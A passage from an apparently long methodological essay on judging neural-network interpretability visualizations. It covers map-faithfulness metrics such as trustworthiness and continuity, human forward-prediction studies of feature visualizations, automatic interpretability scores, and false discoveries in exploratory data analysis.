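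### Trustworthiness and continuity

Unlike most interpretability visualizations, a flat map can be compared with the original points, so a researcher can measure part of its faithfulness without a reference visualization. Two common measures compare each point's k nearest neighbours on the map with its k nearest in activation space. A false neighbour is among the k nearest only on the map, and a missing neighbour only in activation space.

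Trustworthiness penalizes false neighbours, and more heavily if they come from further away. With n points,

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × the sum of (r − k),

where the sum covers every point's false neighbours and r is a false neighbour's original rank. The point's nearest neighbour in activation space has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on.

If a map of ten points has three false neighbours at k = 2, with original ranks of 4, 5 and 7, the sum is (4 − 2) + (5 − 2) + (7 − 2) = 10. The fraction in front is 2 / (10 × 2 × 13) = 2/260, so T = 1 − 20/260, or about 0.92. This score is less impressive than it looks, because placing the points at random would score about 0.52 on average. For large datasets and small k, random placement scores about 0.5, so T should be compared with 0.5 rather than zero.

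Continuity uses the same formula for missing neighbours, but with their ranks on the map instead of their original ranks. Each point has k neighbours in both spaces, so the numbers of missing and false neighbours are always equal. The example therefore has three missing neighbours. If their ranks on the map are 3, 3 and 4, the sum in the formula is 4 and the continuity is about 0.97.

Both measures are needed because a map can do well on one and badly on the other. If PCA projects along the line between two clusters, it draws one on top of the other. Trustworthiness then falls sharply because unrelated points land side by side, but continuity falls less because the original neighbours stay fairly close. If a method cuts a ring open and lays it out as a line, the points on either side of the cut move to opposite ends, which mainly lowers continuity. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving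 visualization* (2023) considers trustworthiness in small neighbourhoods the more important of the two for someone reading a map. That makes sense for checking whether a visible group is real, but if a map splits one concept into two groups, the error may show up only in continuity.

An average can also hide a serious error. If a map cuts open a ring of 100 points, continuity with k = 2 falls only to about 0.99, because just two points lose a neighbour. Colouring each point by its own errors would make the cut obvious.

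Some errors hardly affect trustworthiness or continuity. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly, while the t-SNE map showed patterns that weren't in the data. The two maps still had almost the same trustworthiness, because t-SNE kept most neighbours together and distorted the empty space between them. Bergam and colleagues' impostors keep the original order of the distances, so the same map gets the same trustworthiness and continuity whether the clusters in the data are far apart or nearly touching.

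Ros and colleagues propose to measure the gaps. They divide the map into triangles with points at the corners and compare each triangle's share of the total area on the map with its share in the original space. The deformation is the difference between the two shares divided by the larger one. A triangle that covers 4% of the map but only 1% of the original total has a deformation of (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75, so the map has stretched it. Shading the triangles by deformation would show readers where the method has widened a gap.

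### Seeds, settings and samples

t-SNE and UMAP both involve randomness, so a second run with a different random seed can produce a different map. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. They shifted, turned and rescaled every map to fit the first one as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference. Its size varied greatly between datasets. For one set of points arranged in circles, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

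But a stable map isn't necessarily right. When Nylund and colleagues gave UMAP a smooth three-dimensional cloud with no clusters, it drew nearly the same dense and sparse patches every time. The patches came from chance variation in the sample, which was the same in every run. They reduced the problem, with little effect on quality scores, by adding a little random noise to the data before each run (1% or 5% in their units) and taking each point's median position across the runs. More noise generally made local neighbourhoods worse, though it improved some measures of the overall layout. They tested only UMAP with default settings, and haven't yet tested whether people interpret the combined maps more accurately.

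For the maze network, a researcher could draw 20 maps with different seeds, 20 with different random halves of the mazes, and a few with perplexities such as 10, 30 and 100. Leaving out whole mazes is better than leaving out single positions, because positions in the same maze share walls and paths. The researcher could then count how often two points from the same cluster on the first map stay together on the others. A map of random points with the same overall spread as the activations would be a useful null visualization.

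### A map that led to a better network

Maps can still lead to real discoveries. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) trained two networks to read the digits in photographs of house numbers. They used t-SNE to map the last hidden layer's activations for 2,000 test images. Each digit appeared as two clusters, most clearly in the convolutional network. They looked at the images behind the points and found that, in each pair, one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other contained light digits on dark backgrounds.

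The researchers reasoned that this difference was irrelevant to the task, so removing it from the images should make the networks more accurate. They converted the images to grey outlines, in which edges are bright regardless of which side is darker, and trained the networks again. The fully connected network's accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points from 77.38%, and the convolutional network's rose by 0.65 points from 93.76%. The double clusters also disappeared from the new maps.

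This is a good example of exploration followed by a test, because the accuracy could have stayed the same or fallen. But the result doesn't show that the split caused the original errors. Turning photographs into outlines also removes colour and much of the variation in lighting, which could have raised accuracy by itself. A stricter test would invert the images with dark digits and change nothing else.

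Rauber and colleagues knew that t-SNE can produce misleading patterns. They sensibly advise discarding any part of a map that scores badly on quality measures, but they also say that patterns in high-quality parts can be relied on. The random points on a flat sheet show that this is too optimistic. The split between light and dark digits is convincing mainly because they checked it against the images, where a digit's shade doesn't depend on t-SNE.

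### Structure that the network doesn't use

Even a perfect map of activation space may show structure that has no effect on the network's behaviour. The last hidden layer in Rauber and colleagues' convolutional network has 512 units, and the network calculates ten output scores from weighted sums of their activations. At least 502 independent directions in this space therefore have no effect on any score. A map gives these directions the same weight as the others, so two clusters could be far apart and still produce exactly the same scores. Trustworthiness and continuity would both be high, because the clusters exist in activation space.

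The higher accuracy doesn't settle whether the original network used the split between dark and light digits, because Rauber and colleagues changed the images and trained new networks. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activations of the original network:

1. Use half of the images to calculate the average activations for dark threes and for light threes. The difference between the averages is the shift from one cluster to the other.
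2. Take the dark threes from the other half, add the shift to their activations, and let the network calculate its answers from there.
3. Record how much the probability of each digit changes.
4. Do the same with the shift from threes to fives, to check that the method can change an answer at all.
5. Do the same with differences between two threes from the same cluster, rescaled to the length of the first shift.

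Random directions would be too weak a baseline for the last step. On average, at least 98% (502/512) of a random shift's squared length would have no effect on the scores, so almost any real difference between images would look important by comparison.

If the shift to fives changes the answers but the shift from dark to light changes them no more than the differences within a cluster do, the network probably doesn't use the split from this layer onwards. It may still have used the split in earlier layers. If the shift from dark to light does change the answers, the researcher should check that it hasn't produced activations that no real image would. One way is to invert the colours of each photograph and insert the activations from the inverted copy instead.

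Trim could test the corner groups in ndisp the same way, by shifting the activations of one group to the average of another and recording the mouse's next move. If this hardly changes the move probabilities, while an equally large shift in the cheese-tracking channels changes them a lot, the groups may be real but of little use for steering.

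## Can viewers predict the network from the picture?

A researcher can check a flat map against the original activations without any viewers, but a picture that passes such checks can still mislead people. If the picture seems clear to them, they won't notice the mistake. Forward prediction tests what viewers have understood instead of asking them whether the picture looks clear. They study the picture and predict how the network will respond to a new input, and the researcher runs the network to see whether they were right.

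Most viewers would call the baseball unit's top photographs clear, so the photographs would do well in an opinion survey. In forward prediction, viewers instead predict what will activate the unit, and the researcher can count their mistakes, such as saying that a striped shirt won't activate it.

A low score could mean that the picture is confusing, or that it is clear but false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, includes two measures that help to separate these cases. One is explanation utility:

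P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

The other is how consistently different people interpret the same explanation. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two viewers give the same answer to 70% of two-choice questions and would agree on 50% by chance, then κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The picture has probably misled viewers if they agree with one another but predict badly, and is probably unclear if they disagree.

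### The two-image task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test whether people could predict activations inside a network instead of its final output. In the fullest version of the task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least. These were either synthetic images or photographs. They also saw two new photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. Participants chose the photograph they thought had the higher activation, said how confident they were, and then saw the right answer.

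The researchers had meant the photographs only as a baseline, but the photographs helped people more than the synthetic images did. In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks worked through 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with neither. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

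The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and used 80 units. When participants saw a single strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time with an exemplar and 64% with a synthetic image (65% in the paper's abstract). Accuracy rose when they saw more images and when those included the least activating ones, and it rose more with exemplars. With all 18 images, accuracy was 91% for exemplars and 72% for synthetic images.

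Experts did not do significantly better than lay people, to whom the researchers had described the images as the "favorite images" of a computer program. Participants also did not do significantly better on units hand-picked for their clear visualizations than on randomly chosen ones, but this comparison used ten participants and nine hand-picked units, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result for lay people is more useful because it suggests that researchers can test a new visualization on lay people, who are easy to find, at least with a task this simple.

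Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate how intuitive the synthetic images were, from −100 to +100. The average rating was roughly neutral, but individual ratings varied greatly. Some participants said the images were exhausting to understand, and four thought their gut feeling was the most reliable guide. Yet participants could use the images to predict activations fairly well, and a survey of impressions alone would not have shown this. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not say how the participants did it.

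One objection is that the comparison favoured exemplars because the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units respond to natural inputs. This is reasonable, but a related problem remains. For each unit, the strongly activating exemplars and the correct answers all came from the top 110 or so of 50,000 photographs. These top photographs may resemble one another in ways unrelated to the unit. Suppose a unit responds to grass and its top photographs all show football matches. A viewer who wrongly thinks that it detects footballers would still get full marks by choosing another football match over a teapot.

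### Hiding part of a photograph

A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), made it much harder to succeed by resemblance alone. Supporters of synthetic images say these images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Photographs of dogs, for example, nearly always show the eyes and the face together, whereas a synthetic image might show only the eyes. If the supporters are right, people who have seen the synthetic image should be better at predicting how the unit responds when something covers the eyes.

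The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Because both copies showed the same scene, participants could no longer choose the one that generally looked more like the references.

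Five groups of 50 online participants each saw different references, and each person completed 18 main trials:

| References | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine natural exemplars | 66–67% |
| Five exemplars and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Exemplars blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Participants did significantly better with any kind of reference than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. Exemplars had a clear advantage in the earlier task but not in this one, which suggests that some of that advantage came from general resemblance. Combining exemplars with synthetic images, as researchers often recommend, didn't help either. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants, so the low scores were probably not due to a lack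 of effort.

People scored 60% without references because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered gave the right answer 63% of the time, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. People with references scored 67%, only about four points better than these simple rules, even though the rules ignored which unit the question was about. If the researchers had left out the group without references, they might have compared 67% with the 50% expected from guessing, and the benefit would have appeared to be 17 points instead of seven.

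Agreement between participants was also fairly low, with kappa values of at most 0.40. Participants who saw synthetic images agreed relatively little, possibly because such images are less familiar.

The scores may underestimate what the pictures convey. A square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters, and in some pairs the two activations differed only slightly. People generally did better when the difference was larger, so a researcher who repeats the test should report accuracy separately for small and large differences.

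### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Some of the difficulty might come from the network. GoogLeNet is small and old, and a larger network might have room to give each concept its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the original two-image task on nine networks. They ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them judged each of the 767 units.

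None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and the most recent designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Exemplars worked better than synthetic images for every network on which the researchers tested both. Synthetic images helped more for a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, but exemplars were still better.

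The most important result for anyone who uses top examples is that viewers' accuracy depended heavily on how extreme the test photographs were. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme new photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with exemplars and almost to chance with synthetic images. At the 95th percentile, accuracy with exemplars fell further. The units that people understood best in the easy test were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

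A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. If people can't recognise it as a strong activator after studying the top examples, they know rather little about the unit's ordinary behaviour.

The harder test would be unfair if the less extreme photographs activated the unit for a different reason than the references did. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely because the activations tapered off smoothly instead of forming separate peaks. But the activations might also taper off smoothly if a unit responded strongly to tennis balls and more weakly to tennis courts. The test would then be hard because of a flaw in the references, which show only part of what activates the unit.

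Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses online, but only 76,000 passed all of their quality checks. They rejected responses when people took part more than once, failed very easy trials or answered implausibly fast. A researcher who needs 1,000 good online responses should probably budget for about 1,700.

### Tests of newer synthetic images

Fel and colleagues used the version with hidden parts to test MACO, their method for making more natural synthetic images. Participants saw MACO images, MACO images with the less important areas faded out, older synthetic images, or no references. Each person completed 57 trials, on 19 classes in each of three networks.

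The researchers first tested the original placement of the squares on 42 people. Those who had no references were right 83% of the time, because one square was often on the background, where it obviously mattered less. The researchers therefore moved that square to another object or to a different part of the same object. Without this control group, they might have attributed the high accuracy to the images rather than to easy questions.

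In the main experiment, the odds of a correct choice were about twice as high with the faded MACO images as with no references, and about 2.5 times as high with the ordinary ones. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without references, doubling the odds from 1.5 to 3 would raise this to 75%. The older synthetic images didn't significantly improve viewers' predictions, and MACO's advantage over them was significant.

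But no group saw natural exemplars, the baseline that had beaten synthetic images in the original task. The units were also all in the output layer, where each stands for a known class such as "peacock" or "hot dog". A viewer who recognises a peacock in the synthetic image only has to choose the copy in which the peacock is more visible. Showing the word "peacock" instead of the image might have worked just as well. Researchers most need a picture for units inside the network, which usually have no such word.

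Fel and colleagues analysed the answers of only 174 of the 191 people they recruited. They excluded the other 17 for scoring significantly below chance, which with 57 trials means 21 or fewer correct answers. Even if everyone had guessed, only about six of the 191 would have scored that low by luck, so something else must explain most of these scores. Some participants may have misread the question and chosen the wrong copy on purpose. But a misleading picture would also push people below chance, and excluding them would hide the failure the study ought to detect. It is safer to exclude people for failing separate, very easy trials, and to report the results with and without the excluded people.

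Other tests of newer methods didn't ask for predictions. In the study of VITAL, which imitates the activations of real reference images, 58 participants matched and described images. Matching can show that people recognise what a synthetic image depicts, but if the correct answer resembles the reference images, success partly shows that the imitation worked. Descriptions are useful for measuring agreement, though people would also agree that the baseball unit's top photographs show baseballs.

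In Zhou and colleagues' study of EnergyDPS, which samples images with a diffusion model, four people and two AI models rated images of 100 network features. But a rater can't be wrong about how clear an image looks, so their preference for EnergyDPS doesn't show whether its images represent the network accurately. Zhou and colleagues could add a prediction test fairly easily, because they already generate images at several levels of activation. Viewers could study these images, then rank five new photographs by how strongly they activate the feature. This would also test whether people learn something from the less strongly activating images that they don't learn from the top examples.

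### Can a program take the viewer's place?

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data partly so that others could develop automatic substitutes for human testing.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) defined a unit's interpretability index as the average similarity between the five images that activate it most. If these images look alike, people should find it easier to see what they have in common. The researchers mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how an image network responds to two images.

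The researchers validated this measure by having a program do the two-image task. The program chose whichever new photograph was most similar to any one of the nine strongly activating references, and the researchers checked whether people had made the same choice. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.71 for early layers of the network. Agreement was worse for later layers, so the researchers focused on an early one.

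This modest agreement supports the index only indirectly, because Klindt and colleagues tested the program's choices against people's choices but compared units using a different quantity, the similarity among top examples. They also applied it to a network trained on a different set of images. The index might still rank units sensibly, but this validation isn't enough to justify relying on it for a new kind of picture.

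Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a better substitute, the machine interpretability score. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements, and works as follows:

1. For each of the two new photographs, a program calculates the average similarity to the most activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the least activating ones. The result is D₊ for the photograph with the high activation and D₋ for the other.
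2. It converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(D₊ − D₋))). The constant α sets how quickly the probability rises with the difference.
3. It averages p over 20 pairs of photographs for the same unit.

Suppose the correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the most activating references and 0.30 to the least activating ones, so D₊ is 0.30. If the other photograph's similarities are 0.35 and 0.45, D₋ is −0.10. With an α of 5, chosen for this example, p is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If both photographs resembled the references equally, p would be 0.5.

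The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had judged. Across all the judged units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with the proportion of people who chose correctly. With only about 30 people judging each unit, chance variation would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82.

They also tested the score on new units, which is more convincing. In GoogLeNet and another network, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. Predicted accuracy averaged 99% for the easy units and around 60% for the hard ones. When 236 people then did the task, their results were close to these predictions. The correlation was 0.85, though choosing only extreme units tends to raise a correlation.

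The score made it possible to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, which fits the earlier result that newer networks were no easier to understand.

The score's success also reveals a weakness in the original task. The program uses only which images activate a unit most and least, and how alike images look, so it has no information about how the unit works. If this is enough to predict people's scores almost as well as chance variation allows, people may also be choosing mostly by appearance. A high score would then show that a unit's top examples look alike, not that viewers understand the unit.

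Top examples can look alike for reasons mostly unrelated to what a network learned. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns as often for random directions in BERT as for its units. Klindt and colleagues found that groups of images with similar activations were more interpretable than single units, but this was already true before training. Anyone using an automatic score should therefore also calculate it for an untrained copy of the network.

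### The risks of AI raters

Automatic scoring has become routine for the labels that language models write for features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two versions. In simulation scoring, a model uses the label to estimate the feature's activation on each piece of a text. In detection scoring, it only decides which texts activate the feature. Detection scoring and the use of openly available models together made scoring about 150 times cheaper.

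Both are forward prediction with an AI model as the viewer, so each question at least has a correct answer. But Heap and colleagues' random networks often scored nearly as well as trained ones. Also, a label that helps a language model may not help a person. The model might recognise an obscure programming convention from its name, while a person would need several examples.

A similar problem could arise with images, because DreamSim combines networks that process images in much the same way as the ones under study. It may respond to shared textures that people overlook, and its score would then overestimate how well people can interpret a unit. The validation with 236 people makes this less worrying for photographs and ordinary image classifiers. But nobody has validated the score on pictures like ndisp's coloured mazes, and a network trained on photographs may not measure well whether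 two patterns of coloured squares mean the same thing.

A score may also become less reliable once people try to improve it. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope that researchers will use their score to train networks that are easier to interpret. A network's score could rise, for example, if each unit's top examples shared a background colour. Viewers would then pass the two-image task more often, even if they learned less about the network.

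Clarity ratings from AI models, like the two in Zhou and colleagues' study, can't be checked against correct answers because there are none. A researcher can only compare them with human ratings, which have no correct answers either. Close agreement between two AI models is weak evidence if they learned from similar data. Borowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which automatic measures of explanation quality didn't match people's rankings.

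A sensible compromise is to let a program score every unit and then test a sample on people. The sample should include units with middling scores as well as the best and worst, because a program can tell the extremes apart and still rank the units in between badly. If the program and the people disagree about a particular kind of picture, the researcher should go by the people, since the program is supposed to estimate their understanding.

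### Middling activations and groups of units

Even with human viewers, the usual tests cover a small part of what a network does. Nearly all of them use inputs that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly, although most inputs lie in between. Klindt and colleagues had their program compare images from narrower ranges of activation, the narrowest being the 45th to 55th percentiles. Its accuracy fell as the range narrowed, both for single units and for groups.

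Part of this fall is unavoidable, since two inputs with nearly equal activations are hard to order however good the picture is. The fairest approach is to choose several differences in advance, such as 10, 30 and 60 percentile points, and draw pairs for each from the whole range of activations. A good picture of the unit should help people order pairs with large differences anywhere in that range. If people succeed only when one of the inputs is near the top, they have learned little more than how to recognise the top examples.

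The tests also cover one unit at a time, which assumes that single units are the right things to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel defend this by noting that people do better than chance, but they accept that networks may also use several units together to represent things.

Klindt and colleagues tested whether pairs of units are more interpretable than single units. They added the activations of two units, calculated the interpretability index of the sum, and subtracted the index of the more interpretable unit. Most pairs scored lower than their better unit, but a good fraction scored higher. Units with a high index gained the least from a partner. So a unit can look meaningless alone and still be part of something people would recognise, and a study that shows it alone would record a failure.

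Prediction is harder with ndisp because its colours depend on all the channels of a layer at once, so viewers have no single activation to predict. They can, however, predict what the mouse will do.

### A study with twenty questions

In a small study, each viewer might answer 20 two-choice questions. Of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible patterns of right and wrong answers, 21,700 have at least 15 right, so a viewer who guesses every answer has a probability of about 0.02 of getting 15 or more. For 14 or more, the probability is about 0.06, so 15 is the lowest score that meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

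Viewers who have learned something can still miss this mark:

| How often the viewer is right in the long run | Probability of 15 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

Twenty questions are enough to detect an effect as large as the one exemplars had in the first two-image experiment, but would usually miss a smaller one, like the 67% in the test with hidden parts. Testing five viewers and reporting only the best would also be misleading, because if all five guess, the probability that at least one gets 15 or more right is about 10%.

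The calculation also assumes that viewers would be right half the time without the picture. If they would be right 60% of the time, as in the test with hidden parts, they would have a 13% chance of scoring 15 or more out of 20 even if the picture didn't help. The researcher then needs a comparison group that answers without the picture. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80%, each group must answer about 80 questions, or four viewers with 20 questions each. Detecting a rise from 60% to 67% would take about 740 questions per group, or 37 viewers. Both figures are minimums, since answers from the same viewer, or about the same maze, are not fully independent.

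Trim could run such a test at the square where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner. Viewers would first see ten example mazes with ndisp's colours and the mouse's actual choice, then predict the choice in 20 new coloured mazes. The mouse should go to the cheese in half of the new mazes and to the corner in the other half, so that viewers can't do well by always giving the same answer.

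A second group would see the same mazes without colours, and a third would see the grey printouts of the channels. The second group is essential because people may guess the mouse's choice from the position of the cheese alone. If ndisp's colours only make the cheese easier to see, the first two groups should do about equally well. A fourth group could see colours from an untrained copy of the network, to test whether any benefit depends on what the network learned or only on having a colourful picture.

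The 20 mazes should include some in which the network gives the two directions nearly equal probabilities, such as 55% and 45%. These are the counterpart of middling activations. Few viewers will get them right consistently, but Trim could also ask them how close the probabilities are. If only the viewers with ndisp's colours can tell the close decisions from the clear ones, the colours contain information about the network that the maze itself doesn't show.

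## How many patterns found by exploring are real?

A prediction test checks one picture, but researchers have usually looked at many others before they find one worth testing. An ndisp user who can choose from fifteen layers, five mazes and three ways of grouping positions has 225 possible pictures. Even if all of them showed the activations correctly, a few would probably contain striking patterns that don't appear in other mazes, and those are the pictures people remember and report.

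Generalizing from an accurate picture can lead to a false conclusion. *VizRec* (De Stefani, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a chart in which French wines have higher ratings than others. The chart correctly describes its dataset, but someone who concludes that French wines generally get higher ratings could be wrong. Similarly, someone who sees that all the dead ends in a maze are green can safely report that, but "the network recognises dead ends" is a claim about mazes that nobody has looked at yet.

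### Forty looks

Suppose a researcher looks for 40 patterns, none of them real, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to appear. On average, the researcher will find 40 × 0.05 = 2 false patterns. If the results are independent, the chance of finding none is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 87%.

The share of findings that are false also depends on how many of the possible patterns are real. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) describes an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, 10 of them real, with a test that detects 80% of real correlations and has a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, the analyst finds 8 real correlations and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the findings are false. If only 2 of the 100 were real, the average would be 1.6 real findings and 4.9 false ones,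 so about three quarters would be false. Someone exploring an unfamiliar network doesn't know how many of the possible patterns are real.

In practice, looks are rarely independent, because they all use the same mazes and the same network. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of online notes on statistics, points out that the chance of at least one false alarm in m tests can lie anywhere between α, the false-alarm rate of one test, and mα. For 40 looks, the range is 5% to 100%. The expected number of false patterns is still two, but they may occur together. In the extreme case, the researcher sees all 40 false patterns one time in 20 and none otherwise. Finding the same pattern in many views of the same few mazes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

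Looks at the data are also hard to count. Zhao and colleagues describe a researcher, Eve, who looks at charts of gender, salary and marital status in census data before she runs her first statistical test, which is about age. They argue that an earlier chart counts as a test if she drew a conclusion from it or used it to decide what to look at next, but not if she took it as a plain description. Eve herself might not be able to say which charts count. Depending on the answer, she has tested between two and four hypotheses, and her chance of a false discovery is between 10% and 19% if none of the effects is real.

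Counting charts isn't enough either, since one colouring of a maze with 256 positions allows many comparisons. Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, recount that John Tukey, the statistician who popularised exploratory data analysis in the 1960s, asked how many things the analyst might have looked at, and how many of them had a real chance of being looked at. If Trim would have been just as pleased to see the dead ends, the crossings or the long corridors in one colour, all three count, even if he noticed only the dead ends. The calculation also assumes a 5% false-alarm rate for convenience. Analysts choose this rate when they run a statistical test, but nobody has measured it for people looking at coloured mazes.

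### Twenty-eight analysts and a known answer

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people exploring data report patterns that aren't real. They generated the data themselves, so they knew which patterns were real. Their 28 participants, whom Hullman and Gelman describe as moderately experienced analysts, explored the data with an interactive charting tool and reported any observations they considered reliable.

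Garg and Wang (2022) summarize the method in a set of lecture slides, *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*. One dataset, about sleep, had 10 attributes, such as age and stress level, and 5 real relationships. The other, about shopping, had 12 attributes and 6 real relationships. Participants thought aloud and wrote notes while an eye tracker followed their gaze, then watched the recording and explained what they had been comparing. On average, each person reported 5.5 findings and made another 22 comparisons without reporting anything.

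Zgraggen and colleagues then turned each finding into a precise claim about an average, a spread, the shape of a distribution, a ranking or a correlation. For example, one participant wrote that people over 55 seemed to sleep less than younger people, which became the claim that average hours of sleep are lower for ages 55 to 75 than for ages 15 to 55. The researchers already knew whether each claim about a correlation was true. They tested the other claims on 100 million records generated from the same model.

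Over 60% of the findings were false. In most of the errors, people reported a pattern that didn't exist rather than dismissing a real one. Garg and Wang also give a figure of nearly 75% without explaining the difference. The higher figure may be the false discovery rate, the share of claimed effects that are false, which leaves out claims of no effect.

These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to pictures of neural networks. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, and only five of those pairs had a real relationship, so anyone who reported correlations at random would have been wrong about 89% of the time. In a dataset with more real relationships, the same people would probably have made fewer false claims. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) object in *Odds and Insights* that participants, who faced no penalty for false findings, may simply have tried to report as many findings as possible. They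 contrast the result with a study by Battle and Heer, who asked more focused questions and found an error rate of at most 25%.

Sarma and colleagues tested people who did have a reason to be careful. They showed 180 online participants 12, 16 or 20 graphs at a time and asked which sales regions were profitable on average. Each graph showed the profits of 20 of the 200 stores in one region. Participants gained 50 points for each profitable region they identified and lost 150 for each one they wrongly called profitable. One group saw the profits as individual dots. The others saw either the average with a 50% confidence interval or a curve showing how uncertain the average was.

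People who saw intervals or curves made fewer false claims than a statistical test that ignores the number of graphs, but more than a test that corrects for it. People who saw only dots did worse than both tests. The points were meant to keep the share of claimed discoveries that were false to at most 25%, but no group met that target, and participants didn't become noticeably more cautious with more graphs. So penalties don't solve the problem, but showing uncertainty seems to help. ndisp could show uncertainty by colouring 50 mazes and marking the positions whose group often changes when some of the mazes are left out.

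### Stating a belief before looking

Another possible safeguard is to have people say what they expect before they see the data. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) tested this on 80 online participants in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*. Each person answered 16 questions, such as how phone use relates to sleep or how a programmer's income relates to free time. Half the participants first drew the trend they expected and indicated how sure they were. Everyone then saw a scatterplot and described what they thought the true relationship was.

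Most of the plots had only nine points, and six of the 16 were misleading because the visible trend clearly differed from the true one. People who had stated their beliefs first were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Their false discovery rate was 47.2%, compared with 53.5% for the others. The paper accurately describes this as 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries, but almost half the relationships claimed by people who had stated their beliefs first were still false.

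The design also favoured people who relied on their prior beliefs. Koonchanok and colleagues had asked 40 other people what they believed about each topic and set the true relationships to match the average answer. Someone who distrusted a misleading plot and relied on common sense would therefore usually have been right. A researcher exploring a new network can't count on this, because common sense about its middle layers may be wrong or may not exist.

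Stating a belief can also make people resist good evidence. Participants who had stated theirs were less likely to trust the larger samples, which had 40 points and always reflected the truth. One wrote that a large sample was "wrong in some sense" because it didn't match the belief. Trim and Grayston reacted similarly when one type of corner had fewer groups than the others, and they split a group to complete the pattern. A second experiment, with 120 people, tested whether highlighting the points that contradicted a person's belief, or showing the uncertainty of the trend, would reduce this resistance. Neither made a reliable difference. Everyone in that experiment stated their beliefs first, so it doesn't show whether the original benefit would recur.

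Still, stating a belief added almost no time to the task. For ndisp, Trim could sketch the expected colours on a blank maze before running the program. The sketch would show which patterns he had predicted and which he had only explained afterwards, though it might not make him a better judge.

### Adjusting the method until it looks right

Repeatedly changing the method can also produce false patterns. *Feature Visualization*, an essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, points out that researchers who make synthetic images of units keep the changes that make the images easier to understand.

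The essay compares this to a psychologist who changes the rules for excluding participants until a result becomes statistically significant. The network's properties correspond to the psychologist's data, the procedure to the statistical analysis, and the images to the results. The researchers' sense that an image is intelligible corresponds to the threshold for significance. The essay concludes that the images can't test whether a network's units learn features people can understand. To test that, researchers would have to specify the procedure beforehand.

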